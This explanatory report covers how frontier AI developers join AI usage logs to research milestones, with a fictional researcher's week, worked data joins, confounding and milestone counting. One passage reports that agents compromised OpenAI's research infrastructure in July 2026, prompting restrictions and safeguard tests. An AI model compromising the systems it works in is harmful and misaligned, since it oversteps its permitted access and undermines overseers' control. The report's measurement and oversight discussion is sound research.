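# Linking records of AI use to research milestones inside frontier AI developers

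## What does it mean to link AI use to research results?

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, now use those models to help build the next ones. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They automatically record how their staff use AI, and separately record the experiments, training runs and model releases that the staff produce. Linking AI use to research results means joining these records by person or project to examine whether the AI use accounts for any of the results.

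A frontier developer's research staff do two broad kinds of work. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas deserve computing time. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, look for bugs and assemble datasets. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes this division and says the two jobs overlap. Everyone shares the same pool of specialised computers, known as compute.

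Someone proposes a change, such as a cleaner dataset or a new way of rewarding the model during training, writes code for it, and tests it on a small model. Most changes go no further. Promising ones get a larger test, and those that still work go into a core training run, the long and expensive computation that produces the next model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says that capabilities advance only when all the steps succeed together, and that a failure at any one of them can delay the whole loop.

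### Two records of one week

The first kind of record is usage telemetry. When a researcher queries a model or starts a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs code over many steps), the company's software logs who used which model, when, for how long, and how many tokens the model read and wrote. Tokens are the small units of text that developers use to measure and price model use. Sometimes the log also includes the task.

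The second kind is research milestones, which are dated events that somebody else can check, such as an experiment completed, a training run launched or a result shipped in a model. Other systems record these, mostly the ones that store code and schedule jobs on the shared computers.

Petra is a fictional researcher, and the numbers in her example are invented. She suspects that near-identical maths problems in the training data are making her company's model worse at maths, and she wants to filter them out.

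| Day | What Petra does | Usage telemetry | Research milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Reads old results, writes a plan | Six short calls to a chat model, 22 minutes in all | None |
| Tuesday | Has an agent write the filter, then reviews it | One agent session, three hours | One code change merged |
| Wednesday | Launches twelve small training runs and leaves an agent to watch them | One agent session, eleven hours | Twelve runs launched, four of which crash |
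| Thursday | Has an agent find the fault and restart the four runs | Two agent sessions, 90 minutes | One bug fix merged, twelve runs complete |
| Friday | Finds a small gain in two of the twelve runs and asks for a bigger test | One agent session drawing charts, 25 minutes | One result recorded, one larger run approved |

Measured by hours or tokens, Petra used AI most on Wednesday, but the agent spent most of that day waiting. Her two important decisions, on Monday about what to try and on Friday about what to pursue, barely show up in the telemetry. The idea came from a colleague over lunch and appears in neither record. The event that matters most to the company, the decision on whether to add the filter to the core training run, is still weeks away, and somebody will then have to trace it back to this week.

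Real researchers describe a similar imbalance. In Owen (2024), *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, eight researchers called planning and hypotheses vital but quick, and said coding and debugging took up most of their time. Those interviews took place before coding agents were very useful, but telemetry still shows a similar pattern. OpenAI sorted its researchers' agent tokens by type of work, using a task list published by the research group Epoch AI, and found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of them in August 2026.

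### From use to a better model

Petra's week follows a sequence of four stages, starting with AI use, which is counted in tokens, sessions, and hours of agent time. Use leads to activity, meaning code merged and jobs launched. Activity sometimes leads to output, a research result that holds up, like the filter that helped in two runs. Output occasionally leads to an outcome, which is a better model.

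Any step between AI use and better models can fail. An agent can use tokens all night on a job that has hung. Engineers can merge code that no experiment needs, and a sound result can duplicate one that another team already has. So a tenfold rise in use could come with a large improvement in the models or with none.

Most figures that developers have published cover only the first two links. OpenAI's September post reported its researchers' spending on agents and their growing number of experiments, and warned that overall progress probably wouldn't grow as fast as either. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and called that multiple "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Anthropic has also estimated that Claude, its AI model, leads 26% of the company's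 AI research and development. That figure, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, describes who does the work but doesn't measure how good the results are.

Two publications from November 2026 go further along the chain. OpenAI's follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), covers improvements in model capability as well as agent use. (OpenAI calls those improvements "outputs"; in the chain above they are the outcome.) The other came from METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI, after eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This estimate covers the last link in the chain but doesn't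 by itself connect the faster improvement to anyone's use of AI.

### Uplift, counterfactual, confounding

Uplift is how much more, or how much faster, people produce with AI than they would without it. A cook who chops vegetables in 10 minutes with a food processor instead of 30 by hand gets a threefold uplift on chopping. If the stew then has to simmer for 90 minutes, dinner takes 100 minutes instead of 120, an uplift of only 1.2 on the whole meal. Anyone who quotes an uplift figure should therefore specify whether it applies to a single task or the whole process.

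Amdahl's law, from computer science, describes how speeding up one part of a process helps the whole less and less, because the other parts become the bottleneck. Suppose coding and debugging take up 60% of a research project's time and agents make them ten times faster. The project then takes 46% of its original time (40% plus 6%), so it goes about 2.2 times as fast. Even if coding and debugging took no time at all, the project would go only 2.5 times as fast. Toner and colleagues treat this as one of several ways automation could play out. Some of the experts at their workshop expected such bottlenecks to make progress plateau, while others thought improving AI would remove them one after another.

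The counterfactual is what would have happened otherwise. A driver takes the back road to avoid a traffic jam and gets to work in half an hour. To estimate how long the main road would have taken that morning, she can ask a colleague who drove it or remember how long it took yesterday, but she can't drive both roads at once. Petra's counterfactual is the same week, with the same idea and deadline but no agents. Nobody can observe that week, so every uplift figure depends on some substitute for it.

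The simplest way to estimate what researchers would have produced without AI is to ask them. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff about projects they would have been doing regardless. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with one of its newest models as with no AI. The question was well worded because it held the projects fixed and varied only the AI, but the answers are still guesses, and Anthropic expects that the true uplift was somewhat lower. METR (2026) was more critical of a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report that February. It judged the results to be little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the survey's small sample and framing, and partly because METR's earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

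Confounding occurs when a third factor raises two things together, so that one looks like the cause of the other. Runners in expensive shoes tend to finish ahead of runners in cheap ones. The shoes may explain some of the gap, but keen runners also train more and spend more on shoes, and a slow runner who buys an expensive pair will probably stay slow. In a research organisation, skill can be a confounder, because a strong researcher may adopt agents early and would have produced more anyway. A deadline can be one too, because it raises everyone's AI use and output in the same fortnight.

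### Who wants the answer

Managers setting an AI budget need to know what the company gets for the money. At OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October 2026, at the prices the company charges outside customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000 per researcher, though list prices aren't what the computing costs OpenAI. In August the gap between the median and the 90th percentile had been more than tenfold, which Fortune (2026) took to mean that a few people had worked out how to run many agents while most used them sparingly and hesitantly. It makes sense to teach everyone else the heavy users' habits if those users get more done, but to cap their spending if they don't. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would trade to keep coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's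 compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. These answers show that researchers value the tools, but they don't measure how much more research the company gets.

Safety teams worry instead that AI will speed up its own development faster than people can check it. Toner and colleagues say this raises the risk in two ways, because people understand and control less of the research and have less time to react to what it produces. Anthropic addresses this concern in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safeguards to what its models can do. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions for the policy's threshold of dramatic acceleration. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the speed-up must be plausibly attributable to AI automating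 the research rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

The second condition is a causal claim, so no count of tokens or code changes can settle it. The answer matters because Anthropic plans to have stronger protection against theft of its models and closer monitoring of its own AI development in place by the time it crosses the threshold. In early November 2026 the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation, thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

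Before they could write rules, governments would need to know how AI use is linked to research results. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the decisions they face: what to make companies report, whether to require a minimum of human involvement in AI research, and where to set regulatory thresholds. IFP, a think tank in Washington, has proposed an "if-then" scheme in which developers who cross a threshold on risky automated research get incentives to shift resources towards spreading AI's benefits or making further automation safer. That scheme depends on someone being able to tell when a developer has crossed the threshold.

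The public also has a claim to this information, and the developers say they agree. Anthropic published its automation figures because "the public needs more information", Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. OpenAI wants the law to require every developer, including itself, to do such tracking. For now, outsiders depend on what companies choose to release, which Toner and colleagues call patchy. They also doubt that better data would settle the debate about where automation is heading, because people who expect an explosion and people who expect a plateau can each explain away most of the evidence.

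### Occurring together and causing

Suppose a developer joins its records without error and finds that the tenth of its researchers who use agents most complete three times as many experiments as the rest. The agents may be the cause, but the heavy users may also be better researchers or sit on teams with a bigger share of the compute. The cause could even run the other way, since someone with many experiments to run needs many agents to watch them. The joined records would show the same pattern in each case, so they can't establish what caused what, which is what everyone in the previous section wants to know.

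In August 2026, OpenAI recorded its highest number of experiments per active experimenter since it began counting in January 2025. The rise coincided with wider use of Codex, its coding agent, but OpenAI noted that its available compute had also grown significantly. More compute lets people run more experiments whether or not an agent helps them, so the rise alone doesn't show how much Codex contributed.

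According to *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* by 80,000 Hours (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI), METR tried to work out how much of Anthropic's acceleration as a company was due to AI. It ruled out growth in compute as the source. It concluded that a hiring spree, a large amount of new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but that none of these could explain why it had lasted. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number from the public version, including most of the evidence that METR found most convincing, and METR conceded that readers have to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

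## How are usage logs joined to experiments, training runs and releases?

Joining two sets of records requires a key, a value that appears in both. A hospital can match a patient's prescriptions to her blood tests because both include her patient number. No single key links the records of a research idea from the first prompt to a released model, so an analyst has to join several systems in sequence, matching first on a person's account, then on a code change, then on a job number.

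### Where the records sit

| Source | One record is | Main fields | Keys it shares with other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent session logs | A session, or one event within it | User, model, tokens, cost, commands run, repository | Account, session number, commit |
| Model gateway logs | One request to a model | Signed-in user, model, tokens, time | Account, request number |
| Code repository | One saved code change (a commit) | Author, time, files and lines changed, reviewers | Account, commit |
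| Experiment tracker | One run | Owner, settings, measurements during the run | Commit, run number, job number |
| Cluster scheduler | One job | Submitter, project, processors used, start, end, whether it crashed | Account, job number |
| Evaluation results | One test of one saved model | Benchmark, score, date | Run number or model version |
| Release records | One released model | Version, date, changes included | Model version |

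A gateway is a server that a company's model requests pass through, so it also captures short chat calls that never become an agent session. The scheduler decides which jobs run on the shared computers and when. The commit is the main link between records in the middle of the table, because version control software identifies each commit by a hash, a long string computed from its contents, which other systems can store.

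Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, shows how much an agent log can hold. Each event carries a session number and a prompt number, which is shared by everything the agent does until the user's next prompt. Events for model requests add the model, the token counts, the duration and an estimated cost. With extra settings on, the log also includes the repository and the hash of any commit the agent makes. The prompt number appears only on individual events, never on the running totals that feed most dashboards, because keeping a separate total for every prompt would overload the database. A company that keeps only the totals therefore can't trace a result back to a prompt, though it can still chart its spending.

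Claude Code can also pass a trace ID to any program it starts. If the script that launches a training run stores that ID with the job, the prompt and the job share a key, so nobody has to infer the connection. But Anthropic still labels the feature beta and leaves it off by default.

Outsiders can see a joined dataset of this kind on GitHub, the code-sharing site. Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLogs*, collected 635,886 agent sessions from 40,565 public repositories and linked them by number to their tasks, users and pull requests (proposed code changes awaiting review). Earlier datasets offered either breadth or detail. According to *Between the Commits* (2026), AIDev has 932,791 pull requests written by agents but no transcripts of the sessions behind them, while SWE-chat has transcripts but held a median of only eight sessions per repository in the edition the paper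 examined. *AgentLogs* is missing the model for 25.3% of sessions and has no table of commits, so tracing a session to its code requires searching the log text.

### Joining Petra's week

Petra, the fictional researcher who wanted to filter near-identical maths problems out of the training data, left records in several of these systems. The first extract comes from the agent logs.

| Session | Day | Account | Agent hours | Repository | Commit |
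|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Tuesday | petra.k | 3.0 | data-filter | a1 |
| 102 | Wednesday | petra.k | 11.0 | data-filter | None |
| 103 | Thursday | petra.k | 1.0 | data-filter | b7 |
| 104 | Thursday | train-bot | 0.5 | None | None |
| 105 | Friday | petra.k | 0.4 | None | None |

The scheduler holds the jobs.

| Jobs | Launched | Account | Commit | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | Wednesday | pk447 | a1 | Completed |
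| 9–12 | Wednesday | pk447 | a1 | Crashed |
| 13–16 | Thursday | train-bot | b7 | Completed |
| 90 | Three weeks later | omar | d2 | Completed |

The experiment tracker and the release records supply the results.

| Result | From jobs | Recorded | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1–8 and 13–16 | Friday | Small gain in two of twelve runs, larger run approved |
| R2 | 90 | Nine weeks later | Filter added to the core training run |

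Petra appears as petra.k in the agent logs and as pk447 on the cluster, so the analyst first needs a list that maps each personal account to its owner. The list needs dates because people change teams and accounts. A gateway makes this easier. When staff sign in to Claude Code through one, every export carries the identity they signed in with, and Claude Code ignores any user name typed into the local settings. The account train-bot belongs to a team, so the analyst should mark it as shared rather than assign its sessions to the likeliest person.

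The repository usually shows which project a session belongs to, and it places sessions 101 to 103 in the filter project. Sessions 104 and 105 have no repository, so the analyst could instead use project labels, which Claude Code lets each team add to every event, or timing. *Enabling the Study of Software Development Behavior with Cross-Tool Logs* (Jaspan, Jorde and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that uses timing, Google's InSession, which combines logs from dozens of tools, from code review to email. It groups an engineer's events into one session when they fall on the same day, within ten minutes of each other, and have the same task identifier or none. InSession counts only events that the engineer actively starts. That was sensible in 2020, but the same rule would discard most of Petra's Wednesday, when an agent worked for eleven hours while she did other things.

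**Commit hashes link code changes to jobs.** Jobs 1 to 12 ran commit a1, which session 101 produced, so the hash connects Tuesday's agent work to Wednesday's runs. This works only if the scheduler or tracker stores the hash at launch and the researcher has committed the code she is running. Claude Code sometimes logs the full hash and sometimes a shortened one, so an exact comparison can miss a match. The link usually breaks when a merge combines several commits into one with a new hash, because the old hashes then match no commit in the main branch.

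Hashes also don't reveal who or what wrote the code. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) points out that git blame, the standard tool for tracing a line's history, can show that someone modified a line but not whether a human, an AI or both did it. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has proposed an open format for recording this. Its records link specific lines in a commit to the conversation and model that produced them, and include a hash of the content that still identifies the lines after they move.

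The analyst links jobs to results in a separate table and counts each result once. R1 draws on twelve completed runs, so merging the tables directly would list it twelve times and credit Petra with twelve results. R2 is harder to link because Omar, a colleague on the core training team, copied Petra's filter into the main training code as commit d2, and nothing in d2 refers to a1 or b7. Unless he named her project in the description or in the release record, the records can be joined only as far as R1.

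The analyst has to choose how much time to allow between AI use and a result. A one-week window links Petra's AI use to R1 but misses R2. A one-quarter window catches both but also includes sessions unrelated to the filter. Different events need different windows, perhaps days for completed runs and several months for anything that ships. The window also has to start early enough to include work done before a code change exists. *Understanding What Software Engineers Are Working on* (2020) shows such work on a developer's timeline, along with several changes overlapping over the same few days.

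The analyst must also decide which date counts. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants, found that 84 of the 128 process and organisational measures in the studies it covered were about time. It also found that even similar measures, such as time to review and time to merge, aren't comparable, because code can be merged some time after it is approved. A company that switches from one to the other halfway through a year will see a jump that doesn't reflect any change in the work. Recent usage also always looks less productive than it is, because some of its results come later. In December, for example, nobody can yet know what October's sessions contributed to a model due in the spring.

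The share of Petra's agent hours that gets linked depends on how strict the matching rules are. Matching only through commits links sessions 101 and 103 to R1, which is 4.0 of 15.9 agent hours, or 25%. Matching on person and week links 15.4 hours, or 97%, but would also link any unrelated session she ran that week. Researchers who study public code face the same choice, and some accept the smaller number. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026), on whether coding agents follow written instructions, analysed only the commits it could most firmly attribute to an agent. That suits a study of how agents behave. For a company asking what its agent hours produced, a rule that discards three quarters of those hours, including the longest session, would greatly understate how much agent time the work took.

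### Session, person, team or project

After the join, the analyst has to decide what each row of the final table describes.

| Unit | Question it suits | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Session | Do agents finish the tasks people give them? | Whether anyone used the work afterwards |
| Person | Do people who use more AI complete more? | Help from colleagues, and work handed on to someone else |
| Team | Does a group's output change after it adopts agents? | Differences between members |
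| Project | Does AI shorten the way from idea to result? | People who split their week, and ideas dropped before they became a project |

Sessions are the easiest unit to count but the hardest to connect to research, because one session can contribute to several commits and one commit can draw on several sessions. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) built the *SWE-chat* dataset from agent transcripts that developers agreed to share, and could match only 47.7% of sessions unambiguously to the resulting lines of code. The definition of a session also varies. SWE-chat counts a whole conversation as one session, while Richards and colleagues count each run of the agent within a task, so a conversation with five requests is one session in the first dataset and may be five in the second. Two developers that both published "sessions per researcher" could therefore be counting quite different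 things.

Person-level data would give an unfair comparison of Petra and Omar. Petra has fifteen agent hours and a small result, while Omar has almost no agent hours and gets the credit for changing the core training run. An analyst would conclude that light users achieve more.

Team-level data accounts for that kind of handover if both people are on the same team, but Petra and Omar aren't. Team averages also hide differences in how people work. A team of ten in which one person runs 30 agent hours a day and the other nine run one hour each averages 3.9 hours, the same as a team where everybody runs 3.9. Even a large developer has far fewer teams than researchers, so chance differences matter more when comparing teams.

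Projects come closest to what a developer wants to know, because a project can collect the sessions, runs and decisions of everyone involved. But someone has to define them, and if teams open a project only once an idea looks promising, ideas that fail before then aren't recorded. The AI hours spent on those ideas are then lost or attributed to other work. The safest arrangement is to store links for individual sessions and jobs and add them up to whichever unit the question needs, because an analyst can't split a monthly team total.

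### Sorting sessions with a model

Logs record how long a session lasted and how many tokens it used, but not whether the person was fixing a bug or planning an experiment. Reading the transcripts would show which, but no company has the staff to read hundreds of thousands of them. So analysts have a language model classify each transcript using a list of labels and their definitions.

The largest published example is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. These people worked in many occupations and were not AI researchers. A model sorted each session into one of nine kinds of work. Writing, fixing, testing and orchestrating code made up about 56% of sessions, operating software 17%, planning or exploring 14%, and analysis or prose 13%.

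Anthropic then compared the labels with the telemetry that Claude Code records automatically for every session. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code showed code changes. This check is useful because the telemetry counts lines added or deleted, independently of the model's reading of the conversation. But it is fairly easy to pass. Building something new and fixing something broken both change code, so a model that often confused them would do just as well. The figure doesn't measure how many sessions that changed code were given other labels. Anthropic also compared its labels with those of a strong reference model, which agreed on the majority of sessions, but two models can misread a transcript in the same way.

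Labelling success is harder, and Anthropic used both a loose measure and a strict one. For the loose one, a model classified each transcript as a success, partial success or failure. The strict one, "verified" success, also required evidence such as passing tests, a commit that matched the work or the user's explicit confirmation. Among people with at least intermediate expertise in their task, 91–92% of sessions were at least a partial success, but only 28–33% were a verified one. Managers had slightly higher verified success than software engineers, which Anthropic suggested may be because managers are more likely to tell Claude when they get what they asked for.

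A developer applying this method to its own research staff would face two limits that Anthropic acknowledges. Anthropic couldn't observe whether anyone later used the code or threw it away, which joining the logs to milestones should show. It also left out non-interactive use, where a program runs the agent without a person present, though it calls this a substantial share of activity. In a research organisation, agents that monitor training runs overnight may well fall into that category.

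To check their labels, Baumann and colleagues had human experts label a sample, tried several models and several wordings of the instructions, and used the combination that came closest to the experts' labels. Human annotators gave 88 of 100 sessions a success score of at least 50 out of 100, and the model gave 87.5% of all sessions a score that high. The model and the annotators could still disagree about individual sessions, and Baumann and colleagues warn against taking the labels at face value.

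OpenAI used an AI agent to measure success on its own researchers' tasks, and reported only tasks whose true outcome it could find. This keeps guesses out of the figures but may also inflate them, because experiments with ambiguous results, which are common in research, count as neither successes nor failures.

### Where the links break

Some work happens in tools that aren't logged. OpenAI notes that its measures cover most but not all coding agent use, because the tools change so quickly. To test Google's InSession, Jaspan and colleagues asked 25 engineers to keep a diary for a day and scored how well the diaries matched the logs, on a scale from −1 to 1. Email scored 0.84, code review 0.81, coding 0.69, and "development time", which combines every kind of development work, 0.45. For a simple yes-or-no comparison, the score is twice the share of agreement minus one, so 0.45 means that diary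 and log agreed about 73% of the time. Among the worst mismatches, the team found tools without logs, missing calendar data, engineers doing two things at once, and engineers who forgot to write something down.

Changes in logging can look like changes in behaviour. When Google started recording when engineers switched to or away from the code review window, measurable review work rose by about two hours per engineer per week. In the GitHub data, 35,080 of the 54,299 sessions between 24 November and 8 December 2025 came from requests for a code review, a type that is rare at any other time. Richards and colleagues suspect that GitHub briefly recorded such requests as agent sessions. An analysis linking that fortnight's sessions to output would show a large rise in AI use with no matching rise in output.

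Shared accounts break the link between usage logs and individual people. Claude Tag lets staff use Claude from a chat channel, where it works under the organisation's identity instead of any member's, and Anthropic tells administrators not to rely on the user fields to identify who made a request. If senior researchers delegate through the channel and junior ones open their own sessions, the senior ones will look like light users in the data.

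Agents that start other agents cause the opposite problem, because one person's account fills up with work she may never have looked at. Claude Code files a subagent's requests beneath the step that launched it, so an analyst can count them under the original prompt or separately. Companies need to choose one method and state it. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was getting 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this figure counts the agents' running time, including that of agents launched by other agents, and doesn't measure how much human work they replaced.

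Ideas often leave no record. *Understanding What Software Engineers Are Working on* warns that logs may miss "idea formation", such as reading documentation, and side investigations that never touch the code. A join that starts from the first logged event will credit the agent with a part in all the work it covers but omit the colleague who suggested Petra's idea.

Abandoned work is also missing from SWE-chat. When a developer discards all of the agent's output, nothing reaches the repository and the transcript never enters the dataset. Baumann and colleagues report an average success score of 73.2, but calculate that the true average would be 65.9 if missing abandoned sessions made up 10% of all sessions and deserved a zero, and 51.2 if they made up 30%. An AI developer that logs its own staff can avoid this problem by keeping every session, whether or not it led to any committed code.

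Work that someone rewrites, as Omar did, may be a smaller problem than it seems. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 cases where a person had deleted the agent's code, and in 92 the code had not come back in another form. But they looked only within the same commit, and a research idea that another team rebuilds weeks later is much harder to spot.

### What bad links cost

Suppose heavy users of AI reach 1.5 milestones a quarter and light users reach 1.0. The two groups are the same size, and bad links put 20% of each group into the other. The group labelled heavy then averages 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 1.4 milestones, and the group labelled light averages 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.1. The measured ratio is 1.27 instead of 1.5, so the bad links hide nearly half of the heavy users' advantage.

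| Share misassigned | "Heavy" group | "Light" group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 10% | 1.45 | 1.05 | 1.38 |
| 20% | 1.40 | 1.10 | 1.27 |
| 30% | 1.35 | 1.15 | 1.17 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

If *m* is the share misassigned, the measured gap between the groups is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2*m*. At 20%, the true gap of 0.5 milestones is measured as 0.3. At 50%, the labels are no better than random and the measured gap is zero. A larger sample doesn't correct this and only makes the estimate of the reduced gap more precise.

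The formula can also be used to estimate the true gap from the observed one. If an auditor traced the accounts and sessions of 200 randomly chosen people by hand and found 40 in the wrong group, the error rate *m* would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14.5% to 25.5%. Dividing the observed gap of 0.3 by 1 − 2*m* then gives a true gap of 0.5, or about 0.42 to 0.61 across that interval. Since the overall average stays at 1.25, the true ratio lies between about 1.4 and 1.65.

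This correction assumes that mistakes are equally common in both groups and unrelated to how much people achieve, which often isn't true. Suppose heavy and light users both reach exactly 1.0 milestones a quarter. Heavy users let their agents commit code and launch jobs, so the log captures the keys automatically and every milestone is linked to the right person. Light users do more by hand and forget to fill in the project field, so 20% of their milestones are never linked to anyone. Heavy users then appear 25% more productive (1.0 against 0.8) when there is no difference. If both groups lost 20%, the counts would be too low but the ratio would be right. An audit therefore has to report error rates for heavy and light users separately and start from a list of milestones as well as a list of people, because a milestone that was never linked to anyone won't appear in any person's record.

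## Which research milestones can be counted?

Before anyone can audit a list of milestones, somebody has to decide what goes on it. Hospitals face the same problem. Births are easy to count, because each one has a date and a certificate and no doctor can arrange a few extra before the end of the month. "Patients helped" is closer to what a hospital is for, but two clerks with the same files would reach different totals. Research produces both kinds of event, and a developer can trust a count of them only if they pass five tests:

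- The event leaves a dated record, made at the time.
- Two people working separately from the same records would count it alike.
- It enters the count once, however many people, runs or code changes went into it.
- Its size is comparable with that of the other events in the count.
- Staff can't easily produce more of it at will.

### A public list of records

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, shows how hard it is to pass all five. Contestants try to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 processors. The model must reach a validation loss of 3.28, a measure of how badly it predicts text it hasn't trained on. The contest's code repository, *Modded-NanoGPT*, lists every record with its date, time, contributors and a short description. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, these records cut the training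 time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

| Record | Date | Minutes, before and after | What changed | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | October 2024 | 31.4 to 24.9 | Muon, a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model during training) | 21% |
| 12 | November 2024 | 7.2 to 5.03 | Moved to a newly released programming tool | 30% |
| 18 | January 2025 | 3.57 to 3.4 | Lowered one setting from 30 to 15 | 5% |
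| 20 | January 2025 | 3.142 to 2.992 | Five changes by six people | 5% |
| 28 | August 2025 | 2.817 to 2.812 | One small change to the model's design | 0.2% |

The dates and training times of the speedrun records are reliable. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) reran 19 of the records on separate computers and got almost exactly the same training times.

It is harder to hold every record to the same standard. Results vary from run to run, so contestants must submit enough runs to show at p < 0.01 that they meet the target loss. The rules waive this for changes that only make the code run faster, since those shouldn't affect the loss. Records 22 to 25 were all of that kind, but later testing showed that two of them, and probably all four, had a mean loss of 3.281, slightly above the target. Keller Jordan, who runs the contest, thought he had probably introduced the error himself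 while re-timing an earlier record, and let them stand. Excluding all four would reduce the count as of October 2025 from 41 records to 37.

Record 21 appears in the list three times, at 2.933, 2.997 and 3.014 minutes, because the timing rules and the software changed. Record 22, at 2.990 minutes, therefore looks slower than record 21's original time. Counting rows instead of record numbers would give the wrong total.

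Each record must beat all earlier ones, so a contestant can't produce records at will, but can choose whether to submit five improvements together or one by one. The number of records is also a poor guide to progress. The six records set in November 2024 made training 2.6 times as fast, while the eleven set in September 2025 made it 1.15 times as fast.

### Six stages inside a company

A frontier developer has no single list like this, but it could count events at six stages between an idea and a released model.

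| Stage | Dated record | Counted alike | Counted once | Similar size | Hard to inflate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment launched | Yes | Needs a rule | Restarts and repeats | No | No |
| Experiment completed | Yes | Needs a rule | Repeats | No | No |
| Result that changed a decision | Only if someone notes the decision | With effort | Usually | Roughly | Partly |
| Change adopted in the main training recipe | Yes | Mostly | Bundles and removals | No | Yes |
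| Training run launched | Yes | Needs a minimum size | Restarts | With a minimum size | Yes |
| Result shipped in a released model | Yes | Mostly | Reuse in later models | No | Yes |

Counting launched experiments requires a rule for what counts as one. Petra's test of the filter appears as sixteen jobs in the scheduler and twelve completed runs in the experiment tracker, but she would call it one experiment. The simplest rule is to count all runs that compare one change with one baseline as a single experiment. Even with this rule, the count is the easiest of the six to inflate, because a researcher with an agent can launch dozens of comparisons overnight.

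A completed run may still be one that nobody looked at. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which scored the logs of 119 research runs by AI agents, does not count such experiments toward its measure of "experiment yield". This is the share of launched experiments whose result the agent read and judged, and did not later withdraw as a bug or a misreading. In one set of tasks, where agents had ten hours to improve a small language model, the yield was 37% of 6,115 launched experiments. It was 24% in a set of chip design tasks and 85% in the speedrun. A company could measure the same thing in its own staff's work by asking them for a one-line verdict on each experiment. But the measure depends on what is written down, so models whose logs omit their reasoning score low on it, whether or not they reasoned well.

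The result that changed a decision is the most useful stage and the hardest to define. Shi and colleagues also have a workable test for this stage. They call a check "consequential" if its result changes the standing of a claim the agent has already written down, either as the first evidence for or against it or by reversing earlier evidence. In one run they describe, 33 of 59 checks qualified. A human team could copy this by noting, before each experiment, what it will do if the result is good and if it isn't. If Petra had written on Wednesday that she would drop the filter unless at least two of the twelve runs improved, Friday's approval of a larger run would clearly count. Without the note, she and her manager would have to rely on their memory of the plan, and most people remember their own experiments as decisive.

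A result can change a decision and still be wrong. In the speedrun, only 16% of the experiments that agents read as improvements beat the run's best result so far, and in the chip design tasks 29% did. Rerunning an unchanged speedrun configuration changes the loss more than most modifications do, so agents often mistook random variation for improvement. Of 324 follow-up experiments in the speedrun, 194 built on an improvement that wasn't real. Human researchers may be more careful, but a company should still repeat a promising run before it counts the result as decisive.

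A change is adopted when it enters the recipe for the company's main model, as Petra's filter did when Omar copied it in. The people who maintain the recipe decide what goes in, and they gain nothing from accepting weak ideas, so the count of adopted changes is fairly hard to inflate. It has a bundling problem like the one with the speedrun's record 20. Teams also sometimes remove a change months later, so the company has to choose whether to count changes added or changes still in place, and use the same rule throughout.

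A count of training runs needs a minimum size, such as a fixed share of the company's compute, or it would include every small test. The number of runs also depends heavily on things other than research. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it restricted its training systems. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing time for reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models of its new Astra class went to runs intended to test the safeguards. On 7 August it restricted Astra further. Over the next week the number of processors allocated to Astra-class runs fell by 59.2%, but allocation to other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the drop. Someone counting only Astra runs would have concluded that research had collapsed, when much of the work had moved to other models.

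Shipping is the hardest stage to fake because outsiders can see the model, but it is slow and rare. A release may contain dozens of changes, and the company may delay it for commercial or safety reasons unrelated to the research. A change that goes into three successive models should count once, on the date of the first release.

### Working the funnel

Fewer events survive each stage, so the sequence forms a funnel. Suppose a team takes up coding agents, and an analyst compares the quarter before with the quarter after. (The numbers are invented, and training runs are left out because the team shares them with the rest of the company.)

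| Stage | Before | After | Change | Survived from previous stage, before | Survived, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launched | 200 | 600 | 3.00 times | – | – |
| Completed | 120 | 330 | 2.75 times | 60% | 55% |
| Decisive | 30 | 36 | 1.20 times | 25% | 11% |
| Adopted | 6 | 7 | 1.17 times | 20% | 19% |
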